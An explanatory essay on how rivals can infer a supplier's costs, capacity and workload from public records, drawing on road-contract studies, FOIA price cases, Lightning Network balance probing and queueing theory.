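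Lewis and Bajari estimated costs from the fact that each builder could have finished a day earlier or a day later but did not. Each rejected option limits what saving a day could have cost. They assumed that this cost rises linearly as the job gets shorter, and that it also depends on how much more work the job needed than its characteristics predicted. They treated the remaining variation as random, with a bell-shaped distribution. They then found the costs that made the actual completion dates most likely.

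At the deadline, saving another day cost an average of $128, compared with an average of $220 for being a day late. The paper's cost curve for an average contract gives $328 at the same point, so the $128 is probably best treated as a rough figure. An unpleasant surprise of typical size raised the cost by $1,220. A rival that knew the average would therefore know very little about any one job, and completion dates alone wouldn't show which jobs had gone badly. A job can also run late because the builder's crews are busy elsewhere.

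The state charged damages on only 24% of the late contracts, because an engineer could waive them once the road was safe for drivers. Builders typically knew about a waiver in advance and could slow down. A builder that finishes six days late with a waiver has no penalty to avoid, so its marginal cost is close to zero, but an outsider who assumes the usual $1,000 penalty will infer a cost of $1,000. Lewis and Bajari had to estimate how often the state would have enforced the penalty across all contracts, and arrived at 45%.

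Completion dates would reveal more if builders paid for every day of work from the first day, an arrangement called lane rental. Every builder, even one running early, would then have a reason to save another day, so each date would show the builder's marginal cost of doing so at that point. Lane rental would also be better for drivers. Lewis and Bajari calculated that charging builders 10% of the cost of traffic delays in this way would produce a net gain of $267,000 per contract, compared with $26,000 under the existing penalties.

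Caltrans' *Project Delivery Directive Number PD-01* describes another arrangement, used on some California projects, in which contractors compete on both the cost of the work and the time they will take, with the time converted into money. The number of days in a bid is therefore evidence of cost, since a bidder has a reason to offer a shorter job until saving another day costs more than the state's daily rate. In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (2011), Lewis and Bajari found that these contracts finished 30–40% faster than similar ones without the incentive.

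Costs inferred from Minnesota's penalties might not apply where incentives are strong. The California evidence suggests that strong incentives may lead contractors to place rush orders for materials, bring in bigger crews and work around the clock. Contractors also can't foresee everything, so the time they actually take may differ from their bid, as Gao, Zhang and Zhao point out in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*. A rival should therefore use the days in the bid to estimate the cost a contractor planned for, and the actual completion date to estimate the cost after things went wrong.

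### Unit prices in court

A rival that knows a supplier's price may still want to know the supplier's costs and markup. American contractors have argued in court that competitors could calculate these from the unit prices in government contracts, and judges have had to decide whether this was feasible.

The fullest argument came in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2004), a dispute over the company's contract to maintain Air Force tanker aircraft. Besides the option-year prices described earlier, the case involved two other kinds of price, and the D.C. Circuit treated them differently.

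Some prices consisted mostly of what McDonnell Douglas paid its subcontractors. The company said that Lockheed, its rival, had most likely asked the same subcontractors for quotes and received nearly the same answers. If so, Lockheed could work out the markup by comparing the quotes it received with McDonnell Douglas's prices. For example, a price of $115,000 for work a subcontractor had quoted at $100,000 would reveal a markup of 15%. The Air Force replied that subcontractors often quote different prices to different customers. The court found that the Air Force had no evidence for this, and reasoned that in a competitive market a subcontractor would quote everyone about the same price. It blocked the release of these prices.

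The other disputed prices were hourly rates for extra maintenance work. McDonnell Douglas claimed that rivals knew it paid the going wage at its San Antonio site, so they could calculate its markup on labour. Its evidence was newspaper articles from 1996, one of which gave an average blue-collar salary of $28,352 at the air base that had previously occupied the site. The court pointed out that the articles didn't include the company's own wages or its spending on benefits, and allowed the rates to be released.

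Both claims relied on the same subtraction. The results differed because the court believed Lockheed knew the cost of the subcontracted work but not of the labour.

Judge Merrick Garland dissented on the subcontractor prices and the option-year prices. He thought McDonnell Douglas had only assumed that its rival received the same quotes, when it had to prove it. There were two bidders for the main contract and few qualified subcontractors, so long relationships could easily affect what each subcontractor charged. His argument seems stronger on the evidence, because a rival that guesses the quote wrongly will get the wrong markup, and nobody had shown how far apart the quotes were.

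Garland also pointed out that the legal test could protect prices for the kind of purchase the public most needs to know about. In a well-known and possibly untrue story from the early 1980s, the Navy bought toilet seats for $640 each. If the wholesale price of a toilet seat is common knowledge, anyone can work out the seller's profit from the $640, so the test would protect that price.

The same court returned to the question in *Canadian Commercial Corporation v. Department of the Air Force* (2008), after a losing bidder asked for the prices in a contract to overhaul jet engines. The Air Force argued that such prices should never count as confidential, but the court disagreed and kept them secret. It noted that two other appeals courts had allowed releases only because the contractors had failed to show that a rival could infer anything sensitive from the prices. Judge David Tatel accepted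 the decision because earlier rulings bound him, but said Garland had been right. He added that publishing prices might save taxpayers money by encouraging lower bids.

As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Expands Application of Exemption for Business Data Under FOIA* (2019) explains, an agency can now withhold confidential business information without a showing of competitive harm. But the information must still be secret, and a 2021 case shows how easily arithmetic can reveal a secret price.

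In *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), a campaign group asked for records of the government's purchases of human fetal tissue for research. The government blacked out the unit prices. According to Venable's *Federal Court Permits the Government's Forfeiture of Contractor's Right to Keep Unit* (2021), it had already released the total cost of transactions from 2016 to 2018 and information showing that the supplier charged the same price for all tissue of the same age. The judge called working out the price per specimen "an exercise of simple math" and ruled that the government had to release it. The government objected that the public figures were not identical to the ones it had blacked out. According to the Department of Justice's *Jud. Watch, Inc. v. HHS* (2021), the court ruled that the information only had to be public and did not have to appear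 in the same form.

The judge said the outcome might have been different if the supplier's prices had fluctuated or it had discounted bulk orders. Dividing the total by the number of specimens would then have given only an average price.

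## What do delivered quantities and shortfalls reveal about capacity?

A rival that has worked out a supplier's price may still not know how much the supplier could deliver. As the first example showed, deliveries put a lower bound on capacity, whatever the supplier's motives. A shortfall can add an upper bound.

The supplier in that example has a true capacity of 50 units a week. In one week its buyers order a total of 46 units and receive all of them, so its capacity is at least 46. In another week they order 55, and the record shows only that the supplier failed to deliver in full. If the cause was a lack of capacity and not a better offer, its capacity is below 55. With *K* for capacity and *Q* for the total ordered, full delivery means *K* ≥ *Q* and a failure for lack of capacity means *K* < *Q*. The observer keeps the largest *Q* delivered in full as the lower bound on *K*, and the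 smallest *Q* that exceeded capacity as the upper bound.

A single shortfall is enough to determine a supplier's capacity that week if the record also gives the quantity delivered. If a supplier promised 55 units and delivered 50 because it could make no more, its capacity that week was exactly 50.

Even the range would be useful to a rival bidding against this supplier for a job that needs 52 units in a week. If the capacity is equally likely to be any whole number from 46 to 54, the supplier has only a one in three chance of being able to do the job.

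When some records are missing, deliveries still give a lower bound on capacity, but shortfalls no longer give an upper bound. Suppose the observer sees only the records of one buyer, which ordered 15 units one week and received 10. The supplier's capacity that week was at least 10, but it could have been far above 15, because the supplier may have delivered another 40 units to other buyers.

Stock has the opposite effect, since a supplier with a full warehouse can briefly deliver more than it can make. Adding up deliveries over a longer period mostly fixes this. If a supplier delivers 480 units over ten weeks and never holds more than 20 in stock, it made at least 460 units in that time, or an average of at least 46 a week.

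### The highest output on record

A supplier delivers the smaller of what its buyers order and what it can make. In a slack market, its highest recorded output is therefore just the highest demand, so an observer who sees few shortfalls can't safely use that output to estimate the supplier's capacity.

Suppose each week has a 5% chance of orders reaching 50 units, independent of other weeks. The chance that thirteen weeks of records contain no such week is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. Over a full year, it falls to 7%. In practice, busy weeks tend to cluster, as they did in American trucking, so the wait for one could be much longer.

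Setting stock aside, a rival that relies on peak output will always err by underestimating the supplier's spare capacity. It may therefore expect a high bid when the supplier is about to bid low.

Repeated peaks at one figure are much better evidence. Suppose the supplier delivers 43, 50, 47, 50, 38 and 50 units in six weeks. If orders were equally likely to be any whole number from 31 to 50 and the supplier could always meet them, the chance of delivering exactly 50 at least three times would be about 1 in 450. Something is probably holding deliveries at 50. It might be the supplier's capacity, a standing order, or the size of the buyer's lorry. If the completion flags show that buyers received less than they ordered in the weeks with 50 units, the limit was the supplier's.

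### Hidden balances on the Lightning Network

The best measurements of this kind of inference come from the Lightning Network, a system for paying in bitcoin without recording every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger. Two users open a channel by locking up some bitcoin, then pay each other by changing how much of it each owns. Anyone can look up the total in a publicly announced channel, but only the two users know how much each owns.

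Suppose Alice and Bob's channel holds 1,000,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), of which Alice owns 700,000. She can send Bob up to 700,000, and he can send her up to 300,000. Users who share no channel can pay each other through a chain of other people's channels, as long as every channel has enough on the sending side. Lightning users call a channel's public total its "capacity", but the hidden balance on the sending side limits a payment. That balance resembles a supplier's spare capacity, because each payment reduces it and payments in the other direction restore it.

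A payment either arrives in full or fails, so there are no partial deliveries to reveal the balance. An outsider has to infer it from which payments succeed and which fail.

Pickhardt, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy of Lightning Network Payments with Uncertain Channel Balances*, set out the probabilities. If a channel holds *c* satoshis and every split is equally likely, the chance that the balance covers a payment of *a* is

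(*c* + 1 − *a*)/(*c* + 1),

which is very close to 1 − *a*/*c*. A payment of a tenth of the channel's total therefore succeeds 90% of the time. For a chain of channels, the chances multiply. With four channels of equal size, a payment of a tenth of that size succeeds about 66% of the time, and a payment of half only 6%.

Under the same model, an outsider learns more when a small payment fails than when it succeeds. If a payment of a tenth of the channel's capacity fails, the balance must lie in the bottom tenth of the range. If it succeeds, the outsider can rule out only that bottom tenth. One bit is the information needed to halve the range, and by that measure the failure gives 3.3 bits and the success 0.15. Payments of that size rarely fail, so the average is just under half a bit. A payment of half the capacity gives one bit whether it succeeds or fails, which is the most a yes-or-no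 answer can give on average.

### Finding a balance by halving

Someone who can choose the amounts should therefore test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. For Alice's balance, a payment of 500,000 succeeds, 750,000 fails, 625,000 succeeds and 687,500 succeeds. Those four tests leave a range from 687,500 to 750,000, a sixteenth of the original. Ten tests divide the original range by 1,024, which leaves it less than 1,000 satoshis wide. In the earlier pricing example, the observer could not choose the spot prices, and nine records narrowed the range only to about a fifth of its original width. Nine halvings would narrow it to 1/512.

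The tests cost almost nothing because a tester can use payments that nobody can collect. Normally, a payment's recipient invents a secret number, gives the sender a coded fingerprint of it, and then reveals the secret to claim the money. A tester makes up a fingerprint that matches no secret, so the payment always fails, and the tester learns about the channels' funds from the error message. If a channel lacks the funds, the message identifies that channel. If every channel has enough, the payment reaches the recipient, who rejects it as unknown.

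In *Probing Channel Balances in the Lightning Network* (2020), Tikhomirov, Pickhardt and colleagues tried this on Bitcoin's test network, where coins have no value, to avoid collecting real people's data. They opened five channels to well-connected users and sent 12,895 payments over about 14 hours. Seven halvings were enough to find a balance to within 1%, and they reached full precision on over 1,000 of the 1,628 channels that responded. Half the channels took less than 21 seconds each, and each could be tested within a minute.

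They estimated that an attacker on the real network would need to tie up at least $1,500 and would get it back afterwards. Failed payments incur no fees. Their own five channels held about four times the bitcoin that the $1,500 figure assumes, so an attack with room to spare would have needed more money.

The tests could not measure every balance. The software capped a single payment at about a quarter of the capacity of the largest usual channel, so tests from both ends could find a balance in the outer quarters of such a channel but not in the middle half. The method also missed unannounced channels. When two users shared several channels, a payment could go through one the tester didn't mean to measure.

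The attack works without informative error messages. Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Privacy in the Lightning Network*, placed their own computers at both ends of a chain so they could see directly whether a payment got through. They also simulated repeated readings of the whole network. If two neighbouring channels each lose 30,000 satoshis in the same direction between readings, a payment of 30,000 has probably passed through both. A rival could do the same by measuring a supplier's spare capacity twice. A fall from 20 units to 5 would suggest a new order for 15.

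### Success rates by payment size

With many suppliers or routes, the share that succeeds at each size shows how their limits are distributed. Waugh and Holz (2020), in *An empirical study of availability and reliability properties*, measured this on the real network in November 2019. They linked a computer in San Francisco to two well-connected participants and sent payments that could not be collected through every channel they could reach, trying each payment at most twice. They tried to reach 4,626 participants, about 95% of those known at the time.

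| Payment | Payments that succeeded | Participants reached |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 72% | 35% |
| $1 | 58% | 35% |
| $5 | 44% | 26% |
| $10 | 44% | 34% |
| $50 | 31% | 9% |
| $100 | 17% | 5% |

(The paper's text gives the lowest success rate as 15%, not 17%.)

The drop from 72% to 58% suggests that about 14% of the routes had a limit between one cent and $1, assuming other causes of failure were equally common at both sizes. About a third of the errors were unrelated to a lack of funds. Most of these occurred because two participants with a shared channel were no longer connected. An observer who treated every failure as an upper bound on a balance would often have been wrong.

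The figures for the largest payments need some caution too. Waugh and Holz had put $100 into one of their own channels and $20 into the other. A $50 payment could leave only through the larger one, which may explain part of the sudden fall in the number of participants reached.

Other tests produced very different results. In one reported by Core Lightning's *c-lightning Plugins 05*, 79% of test payments arrived within 25 attempts. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites another in which over 80% of $10 payments failed even with 25 retries. Success depends on the tester's position in the network, the destinations chosen and the number of routes tried, so one failed payment is evidence about one route, not about how much the recipient could receive overall.

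### What has changed since 2020

The payments have grown. Lourdesamy (2026), in *Bitcoin Lightning Network Surpasses US$1 Billion in Monthly Volume Despite Price Slump*, reports 5.22 million payments totaling $1.17 billion for November 2025. The average was about $224, more than twice the largest amount Waugh and Holz tried. Bitcoin Magazine attributes the growth in volume partly to exchanges moving large sums between themselves. Average channel size has also grown, by 384% since 2020 according to an analysis cited in Bitfinex's *How Institutions and Businesses are Using Lightning*, though Bitfinex is an exchange with an interest in the network's success.

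The old success rates are therefore a poor guide to today's network, but the new figures can't replace them. The new figures count only completed payments, so they have the same weakness as a supplier's peak output. They show that some routes can carry $224, but not how often payments of that size fail.

Kumar (2026), in *Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?*, calculated that in August 2026, 80% of pairs of participants in the network's working core had a route with channels large enough for a payment of 100,000 satoshis. The share that could actually make the payment must be lower, because the calculation treats each channel's entire capacity as available in the direction needed.

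The balances are still private. In *MPFlow*, Rush, Davis and colleagues (2026) had to draw them at random when they trained a program to choose where to open channels. In *Bayesian Binary Search*, Singh, Khanzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe a method for testing balances that is already in commercial production use. A model predicts the balance from public features such as fees and channel size, and each test then splits the remaining probability in half instead of the remaining range. On 89 channels whose balances they knew, this took only 3–6% fewer tests than halving the range. At the finest precision, the average fell from 14.3 tests to 13.8.

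The small saving suggests that public features don't reveal much about a balance, but balances do follow some patterns that a tester can use. When Pickhardt and colleagues tested 500 real channels in October 2020, about 30% had most of their money on one side, while the rest were spread fairly evenly. Kappos and colleagues examined about 136,000 closed channels and found that 69% had paid out everything to a single address, which suggests that one side had been empty. In *A Mathematical Theory of Payment Channel Networks*, Pickhardt (2026) proposes that channels become lopsided because senders look for the cheapest route, so they keep using the cheaper direction of a channel until no money is left to send that way. A tester who expects a lopsided channel can start with a very small payment and a very large one, and may need no others.

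### Reading old orders and placing new ones

Someone reading past records can't choose the order sizes. Upper bounds on capacity take especially long to obtain, because they require a failure. *Payment-failure times for random Lightning paths* (Abedesselam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) models participants who make equal payments to one another at random. In this model, the time until some channel runs out grows roughly with the square of channel size, so doubling every channel makes the first failure take about four times as long. Upper bounds are probably also slow to obtain for suppliers with plenty of spare capacity, since they rarely fall short.

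On Lightning, reading records and running tests are hard to separate because ordinary payers learn from their own payment attempts. In simulations by Pickhardt and colleagues, senders learned most when paying about 80% of a channel's size, because those payments usually failed several times before one succeeded.

A rival in an ordinary trade could also test a supplier by placing orders, but it would have to pay for the goods. Suppose it orders another 20 units at 100 each to find out whether the supplier can make them next week. If they arrive and it can resell them for only 90, it loses 200 on that one test. A supplier that doubts it can deliver will probably decline the order instead of risking agreed damages, but it may also decline for other reasons. At one order a week, ten tests would also take ten weeks, during which the supplier might hire more staff because business seems to be picking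 up.

The supplier also knows who is ordering, unless the rival buys through someone else, whereas each participant along a Lightning route sees only its immediate neighbours. Tikhomirov and colleagues note that a participant could become suspicious of a series of failed payments whose amounts follow a halving pattern, but the tester can send them through an innocent neighbour, who then appears responsible.

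A rival posing as a buyer can ask for a quote on how many units the supplier could deliver by 14 March, which is cheaper because it doesn't have to buy any. But the supplier can exaggerate to win the business, whereas a record of 46 delivered units is hard to fake.

### How long a bound lasts

A supplier's capacity changes as machines break, staff leave and new production lines open, so bounds from different weeks can contradict each other. If the supplier falls short at 55 units in May and delivers 58 in July, and stock doesn't explain the difference, its capacity probably rose in between.

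One way to allow for this is to loosen each bound as it ages. If capacity can change by at most one unit a week, a delivery of 46 units eight weeks ago guarantees a capacity of only 38 today, and a failure at 55 rules out only 63 or more. In many trades the two directions deserve different allowances. A factory can lose a machine overnight but may need months to install another, so an old upper bound is often safer than an old lower one. (Overtime is an exception, because it can raise output within days.)

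Lightning balances go out of date much faster. If a channel forwards 100 equal payments in random directions, its balance typically moves by about ten payments' worth. Channels can also disappear. Kumar found that 38% of the channels open on 1 August 2026 were gone by 4 October, during a wave of security problems and moves by large operators. Even over a period of the same length starting on 1 May, 18% disappeared.

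## What do dates and unfinished work reveal about how busy a supplier is?

A supplier's room for a new order depends on its current work as well as its capacity. A record of when each job began and ended shows how much work the supplier had on hand at any moment.

Suppose a paving firm has two public contracts on 1 July. One is worth $4 million and is three-quarters of the way through its scheduled time. The other is worth $6 million and is a third of the way through. If work goes at a steady pace, the firm has $1 million left to do on the first and $4 million on the second, for a total backlog of $5 million. If its largest backlog so far was $8 million, a rival might estimate that the firm is using about 63% of its capacity.

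Both steps can go wrong. If the crew has really done only half of the first job, the backlog is $6 million and the estimate should be 75%. The highest past backlog has the same weakness as peak output, since a firm that has never had enough work to fill its capacity will look busier than it is. Work for private customers doesn't appear in public files, so a firm busy with such work can look idle.

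### Highway paving in California

Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Estimation of a Dynamic Auction Game*, measured backlog this way to find out how much it raises a road builder's costs. They collected the bids on 2,207 contracts, worth about $4.7 billion, that California's transportation department, Caltrans, awarded between May 1996 and May 1999. Caltrans gives each contract to the lowest bidder and then publishes every bid. A separate performance database, going back to December 1988, gave each contract's duration, the contractor and the amount paid.

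More than 500 firms bid at least once, but most did so only a few times. Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer concentrated on ten large firms that bid regularly and won a quarter of the money. For each firm, they multiplied the value of every unfinished contract by the fraction of its time remaining and added the results. If a contract had finished by the end of the study, they used its actual completion date, which a rival bidding at the time could not have known.

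They then measured how many standard deviations each firm's backlog was from its own average. They also tried dividing backlog by the largest dollar amount the firm had won, which is closer to the estimate of utilisation above. The results were very similar, but they preferred the first measure because they had no accurate figure for any firm's maximum capacity.

A firm with a high backlog was about half as likely to bid as one with a low backlog. Bids were also 2.5% to 7.6% higher, depending on the statistical method, when backlog was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. One of the ten firms showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because experience on one big job made the next one cheaper.

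A high bid doesn't prove a high cost, though, because a firm that faces little competition can also bid high. To infer costs from bids, Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer used a model in which Caltrans offers one contract at a time. Each firm knows every large firm's backlog but only its own cost of doing the job. It submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bid wins if it is below a ceiling Caltrans set in advance. Winning adds to the firm's backlog, which may raise the cost of its later jobs.

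Raising a bid by a dollar earns the firm a dollar more if it wins but makes winning less likely. Write *b* for the bid and *c* for the cost. Let *h* be the proportion by which one more dollar cuts the chance of winning, and *f* the future profit that the firm gives up by committing its crews now. The best bid then satisfies

*c* = *b* − 1/*h* − *f*.

Suppose a firm bids 100, raising the bid by 1 would cut its chance of winning by 5%, and winning would reduce its later profit by 10. Its cost of doing the work is 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. An observer who ignored the lost later profit would estimate the cost at 80.

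The published bids give *b* directly, and they give *h* once the observer has worked out how often rivals bid at each level. Nobody records *f*, but Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer recovered it from the same bids. The spread of bids at each backlog level implies how much profit a firm can expect from an auction, and adding up those expected profits over future auctions gives the value of entering them with a low or a high backlog. The bids can't show how heavily firms discount the future, so Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer assumed that a dollar of profit next year is worth 80 cents today.

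For the ten firms, the median gap between bid and cost was 34% of the bid. On average, about half of that gap compensated the firm for future profit given up. A firm with a backlog two standard deviations below average was more than twice as likely to have a cost under any given level as a firm with a backlog two standard deviations above average.

Changing the discount assumption from 80 to 90 cents raised the median gap only to 36%. However, some inferred costs were negative, and Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer set those to zero. A rival can probably trust the method to estimate a firm's typical cost at a given backlog, but not its cost on a particular job.

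They also simulated a contract of average size with only the large firms bidding. The winning price averaged $539,845 when all of them had low backlogs and $657,016 when all had high ones, an increase of 22%. (The paper gives 18%, which is the difference as a share of the higher price.)

### When everyone is busy

The 2009 US stimulus programme put many road contracts on the market at once. Balat (2011), in *Highway Procurement and the Stimulus Package*, estimated the effect on prices using California's public bid summaries from January 2000 to July 2011.

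Backlog is calculated from earlier contracts, so missing records also distort later backlog figures. Balat lacked data for 264 projects from the first half of 2003 and had to find the winners, their bids and the lengths of the jobs elsewhere. Without that information, the backlogs would have been wrong and the data from 2000 to 2003 would have been unusable.

Balat also accounted for hidden differences between projects, which the earlier study had assumed did not exist. A road may be in worse condition than the files suggest. Bidders know this and bid high, but an outsider may think they are short of capacity. Balat estimated these differences from how many firms requested each project's plans and how many then bid. A firm's cost was 52% higher on the most difficult of four groups of projects than on the easiest, but only 7.4% higher when its backlog was one standard deviation above average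 than when it was one below. A single high bid is therefore poor evidence that a firm is busy, and a rival would do better to add up the firm's unfinished work.

That change in one firm's backlog raised its own bid by 6.9% and the winning price by 4.7%. When Balat changed the backlogs of all ten large firms together, the same firm's bid rose by 26.8% and the winning price by 20.8%. Much of the extra increase came from firms responding to one another, since a firm can bid higher when its rivals are busy.

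Small firms seem to do this too. In a simpler comparison, they bid about 6% more when the backlogs of all ten large firms were one standard deviation higher. This suggests that rivals already track each other's workload. But Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer, who had found that one firm's costs seemed to depend on the backlogs of others, gave another possible explanation, which is that workers and paving equipment may be scarce for everybody when the large firms are busy.

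According to Balat's simulations, the extra backlog raised prices by 6.2% on stimulus projects and by 4.8% on other state projects. Without these increases, California could have bought another $335 million of road work, about a fifth of the stimulus money. Most of this lost work was on projects the stimulus did not fund. Delaying the stimulus projects by six months would have recovered $62 million of it.

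### Bidders in the laboratory

Researchers can't easily tell from road auctions whether bidders would behave differently if they knew less about each other. Saini and Suter (2015), in *Capacity Constraints and Information Revelation In Procurement Auctions*, tested this with volunteers who bid for imaginary contracts. Winning one contract could raise a bidder's costs in the next auction, as a large backlog would. Participants weren't allowed to talk, and after each round they saw only the winning bid in half of the sessions and all the bids in the other half.

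Participants allowed for the future cost of winning, but not enough. Showing them all the bids made the buyer pay far more. Very high bids became more common, and some looked like attempts to collude. A bidder can use an absurdly high losing bid to offer to take turns winning. Saini and Suter point out that most American state transportation departments publish all the bids from past auctions.

Participants in both groups knew who had won the last round, and so whose costs had probably risen. The difference in prices came from the losing bids, so the experiment doesn't show that publishing backlogs would also raise prices.

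In *An Experimental Study on Sequential Auctions with Privately Known Capacities*, Corazzini, Galavotti and Valbonesi (2019) hid each seller's capacity from the other. Two sellers competed in two auctions, and each had one or two units to sell. A seller with one unit would have nothing left for the second auction if it won the first, so it had a reason to hold out for a higher price. Sellers with one unit did bid higher, so a low winning bid was evidence that the winner had another unit. But participants' estimates of how likely this was hardly responded to the bid they had just seen.

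Losers did act on their beliefs, bidding lower in the next auction the more likely they thought it was that the winner had a second unit. So the participants could use information about capacity but failed to infer it from the bids. A firm with years of records and someone to analyse them would probably do better. Its task is also easier if it can see dates, because it can add up unfinished contracts without a theory of bidding.

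### From waiting times to utilisation

A road builder can work on several long jobs at once, so the length of a job is weak evidence of whether the firm is at capacity. In a workshop that handles orders one at a time, an order spends much of its time waiting behind others, so the delay is evidence of how busy the workshop is.

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the delay to the amount of work in progress. If *L* is the average number of orders in progress, *λ* is the average number arriving per week and *W* is the average time from order to completion in weeks, then

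*L* = *λW*.

If a supplier receives 8 orders a week and completes each one half a week after receiving it, on average, it has an average of 4 unfinished orders, including those it hasn't started. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds however the arrivals or jobs vary and whatever order the supplier takes them in. It also applies to road contracts. In Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer's data, Caltrans awarded about two contracts a day and they lasted 156 days on average, so about 300 were in progress at any one time (if those are calendar days).

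The law requires a long enough period without a trend. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) tested it on 1,672 resolved issues from Apache software projects. In separate time periods, the number of open issues correlated at between 0.73 and 0.83 with the arrival rate multiplied by the average time to resolution. In queues where new issues arrived at least as fast as old ones left, issues took about three times as long to resolve as in queues that were shrinking. A supplier that takes on orders faster than it finishes them has no stable average delay to measure, but a rival can see from the dates that its backlog is growing.

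Little's law doesn't give the supplier's capacity. For that, the observer needs a model of the queue. In the simplest one, orders arrive at random, independently of one another, and the supplier works on one at a time. The lengths of the jobs follow an exponential distribution, which means many short jobs and a few long ones. If the supplier can complete *μ* orders a week when it has work to do, the average time to completion is

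*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

Since *W* is half a week and *λ* is 8, *μ* − 8 must be 2. The supplier can therefore complete 10 orders a week, and its utilisation is 8/10, or 80%. The average order takes a tenth of a week to process, so it spends four-fifths of its half-week with the supplier waiting.

The answer changes if the jobs vary more or less than the model assumes. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives a standard formula that allows for this. Write *S* for the average length of a job, *ρ* for utilisation, and *C* for the standard deviation of job length divided by its average. Then

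*W* = *S* + [*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)] × *S*(1 + *C*²)/2.

For exponential job lengths, *C* is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple one. If every job takes the same time, *C* is 0 and the wait is half as long at the same utilisation. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) models renting out idle computers in cars, with task lengths so uneven that *C*² is about 3.8.

Orders may also arrive in batches. *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (2026) explains that a customer whose order arrives in a pair may have to wait for the other order as well as for work already in the queue. The table shows what an observer should infer in each case from the same 8 orders a week and the same half-week average.

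| Orders and jobs | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Single orders, all jobs the same length | 88% |
| Single orders, exponential job lengths | 80% |
| Orders in pairs, exponential job lengths | 73% |
| Single orders, very uneven job lengths (*C*² = 3.8) | 67% |

An observer who knows nothing about the jobs can therefore say only that the supplier is between two-thirds and nine-tenths full. Knowing how long a few jobs took when they started immediately, with no other work ahead of them, would narrow this range considerably.

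Delivering finished orders in batches makes a supplier look busier than it is. Suppose the supplier in the example delivers only once a week. A finished order then waits another half a week on average, so the recorded time from order to delivery averages a full week. The simple model then gives a capacity of 9 orders a week and a utilisation of 89%, although the true utilisation is still 80%.

Priority orders are misleading in a different way. Suppose half of the orders come from favoured customers and go to the front of the queue, without interrupting the job already under way. These orders take 0.23 weeks on average, and the rest take 0.77. The overall average is still half a week, so an observer with all the records will get the right answer. An observer who knows the total number of orders but sees completion times only for favoured customers will infer 65% utilisation, and one who sees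 only the other customers' times will infer 86%. If the supplier instead gives priority to short jobs, the overall average falls, and even a complete set of dates will make the supplier look less busy than it is.

### Why delays rise steeply near full capacity

In the simplest model, the average time to completion for a supplier that can complete 10 orders a week depends on utilisation as follows:

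| Utilisation | Average time to completion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 weeks |
| 80% | 0.5 weeks |
| 90% | 1 week |
| 95% | 2 weeks |
| 99% | 10 weeks |

Delays grow as a supplier gets busier because it has less spare capacity to recover from busy spells. If ten extra orders arrive at once, a supplier running at 50% of capacity has room for five a week and clears them in two weeks. At 95% it has room for only half an order a week, so clearing them takes twenty weeks, and more orders will probably pile up in the meantime. The factor *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) in the general formula has the same effect however much the jobs vary.

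Dates are therefore most informative about a supplier that is nearly full. Suppose a rival knows that the supplier can complete 10 orders a week and can measure the average delay to within 20%. If the delay is about two weeks, utilisation is between 94% and 96%. If it is about 0.2 weeks, utilisation could be anywhere from 38% to 58%. At low utilisation, most of the delay is the time the job takes, which depends on how fast the supplier works, not on how busy it is.

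When a supplier is near full capacity, a rival needs a long record to measure the supplier's average delay accurately. One burst of orders can affect the dates for months, and a rival that watches only during those months will overestimate the usual delay. This matters less to a rival preparing a bid for next week, because it needs to know how long the queue is now.

The steep rise also makes it hard for a supplier to overstate its capacity for long. In the car-computing scheme, a vehicle that claims more computing power than it has will receive more tasks than it can handle and miss deadlines that everyone can check. A supplier that exaggerates to win orders has the same problem. In Minnesota, late completion was evidence of what it costs a builder to save a day, but a run of late jobs across many customers may instead mean the supplier has taken on too much.

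### Queues that nobody recorded

The calculations so far need the date of each order. Some records show only when the supplier started and finished each job, not how long the order waited. *The Queue Inference Engine* (Larson, 1990) shows how to infer the queue from these times.

Larson's example was a bank's cash machines. The bank's computer logs when each customer inserts a card and when the machine returns it, but not how many people are waiting. If one customer finishes and another starts almost immediately, the second was probably waiting. If the machine then stands idle, the queue must have been empty. The log can therefore be used to divide the day into busy and idle spells and to count how many people queued in each busy one.

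A record of when customers started being served doesn't show when they arrived, but each must have arrived before starting. Larson's method combines these limits with the assumption that customers arrive at random. Larson's slides for *The Queue Inference Engine and the Psychology of Queueing* (2007) give a small example. One machine served three customers for one minute each. The first didn't have to wait, but the other two must have queued, because the machine ran without a break. The second customer started at minute 1 and the third at minute 2, so both had arrived by minute 2, and at least one of them by minute 1.

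If arrivals are random, the two arrival times are like two points picked at random between 0 and 2 minutes. The chance that both fall in the first minute is one in four, that one falls in each minute is one in two, and that both fall in the second is one in four. The log rules out the last case, because the machine would have stood idle at minute 1. That leaves a one in three chance that both arrived in the first minute, with an average wait of 60 seconds. There is a two in three chance that one arrived in each minute, with an average wait of 30 seconds. The expected wait is therefore 40 seconds.

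The observer doesn't need to know how often customers arrive, because the log gives the number who queued. The method works with several machines and any pattern of service times, even if people are served out of order. It gives exact averages if the arrival rate is constant, and good approximations if the rate changes slowly. According to the slides, Larson applied it to post offices and banks, and to staffed counters at Boston's Logan Airport.

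A rival could use this method on a repair shop whose records include when each job started and finished. Jobs that follow one another without a gap suggest a queue, and the pattern of start times suggests how long the queue was. The method would fail if the shop takes bookings weeks ahead, because it works only if everyone who waited arrived during the busy spell. It could also miss a queue if the mechanics need time to set up between jobs, because the gaps would look like idleness.

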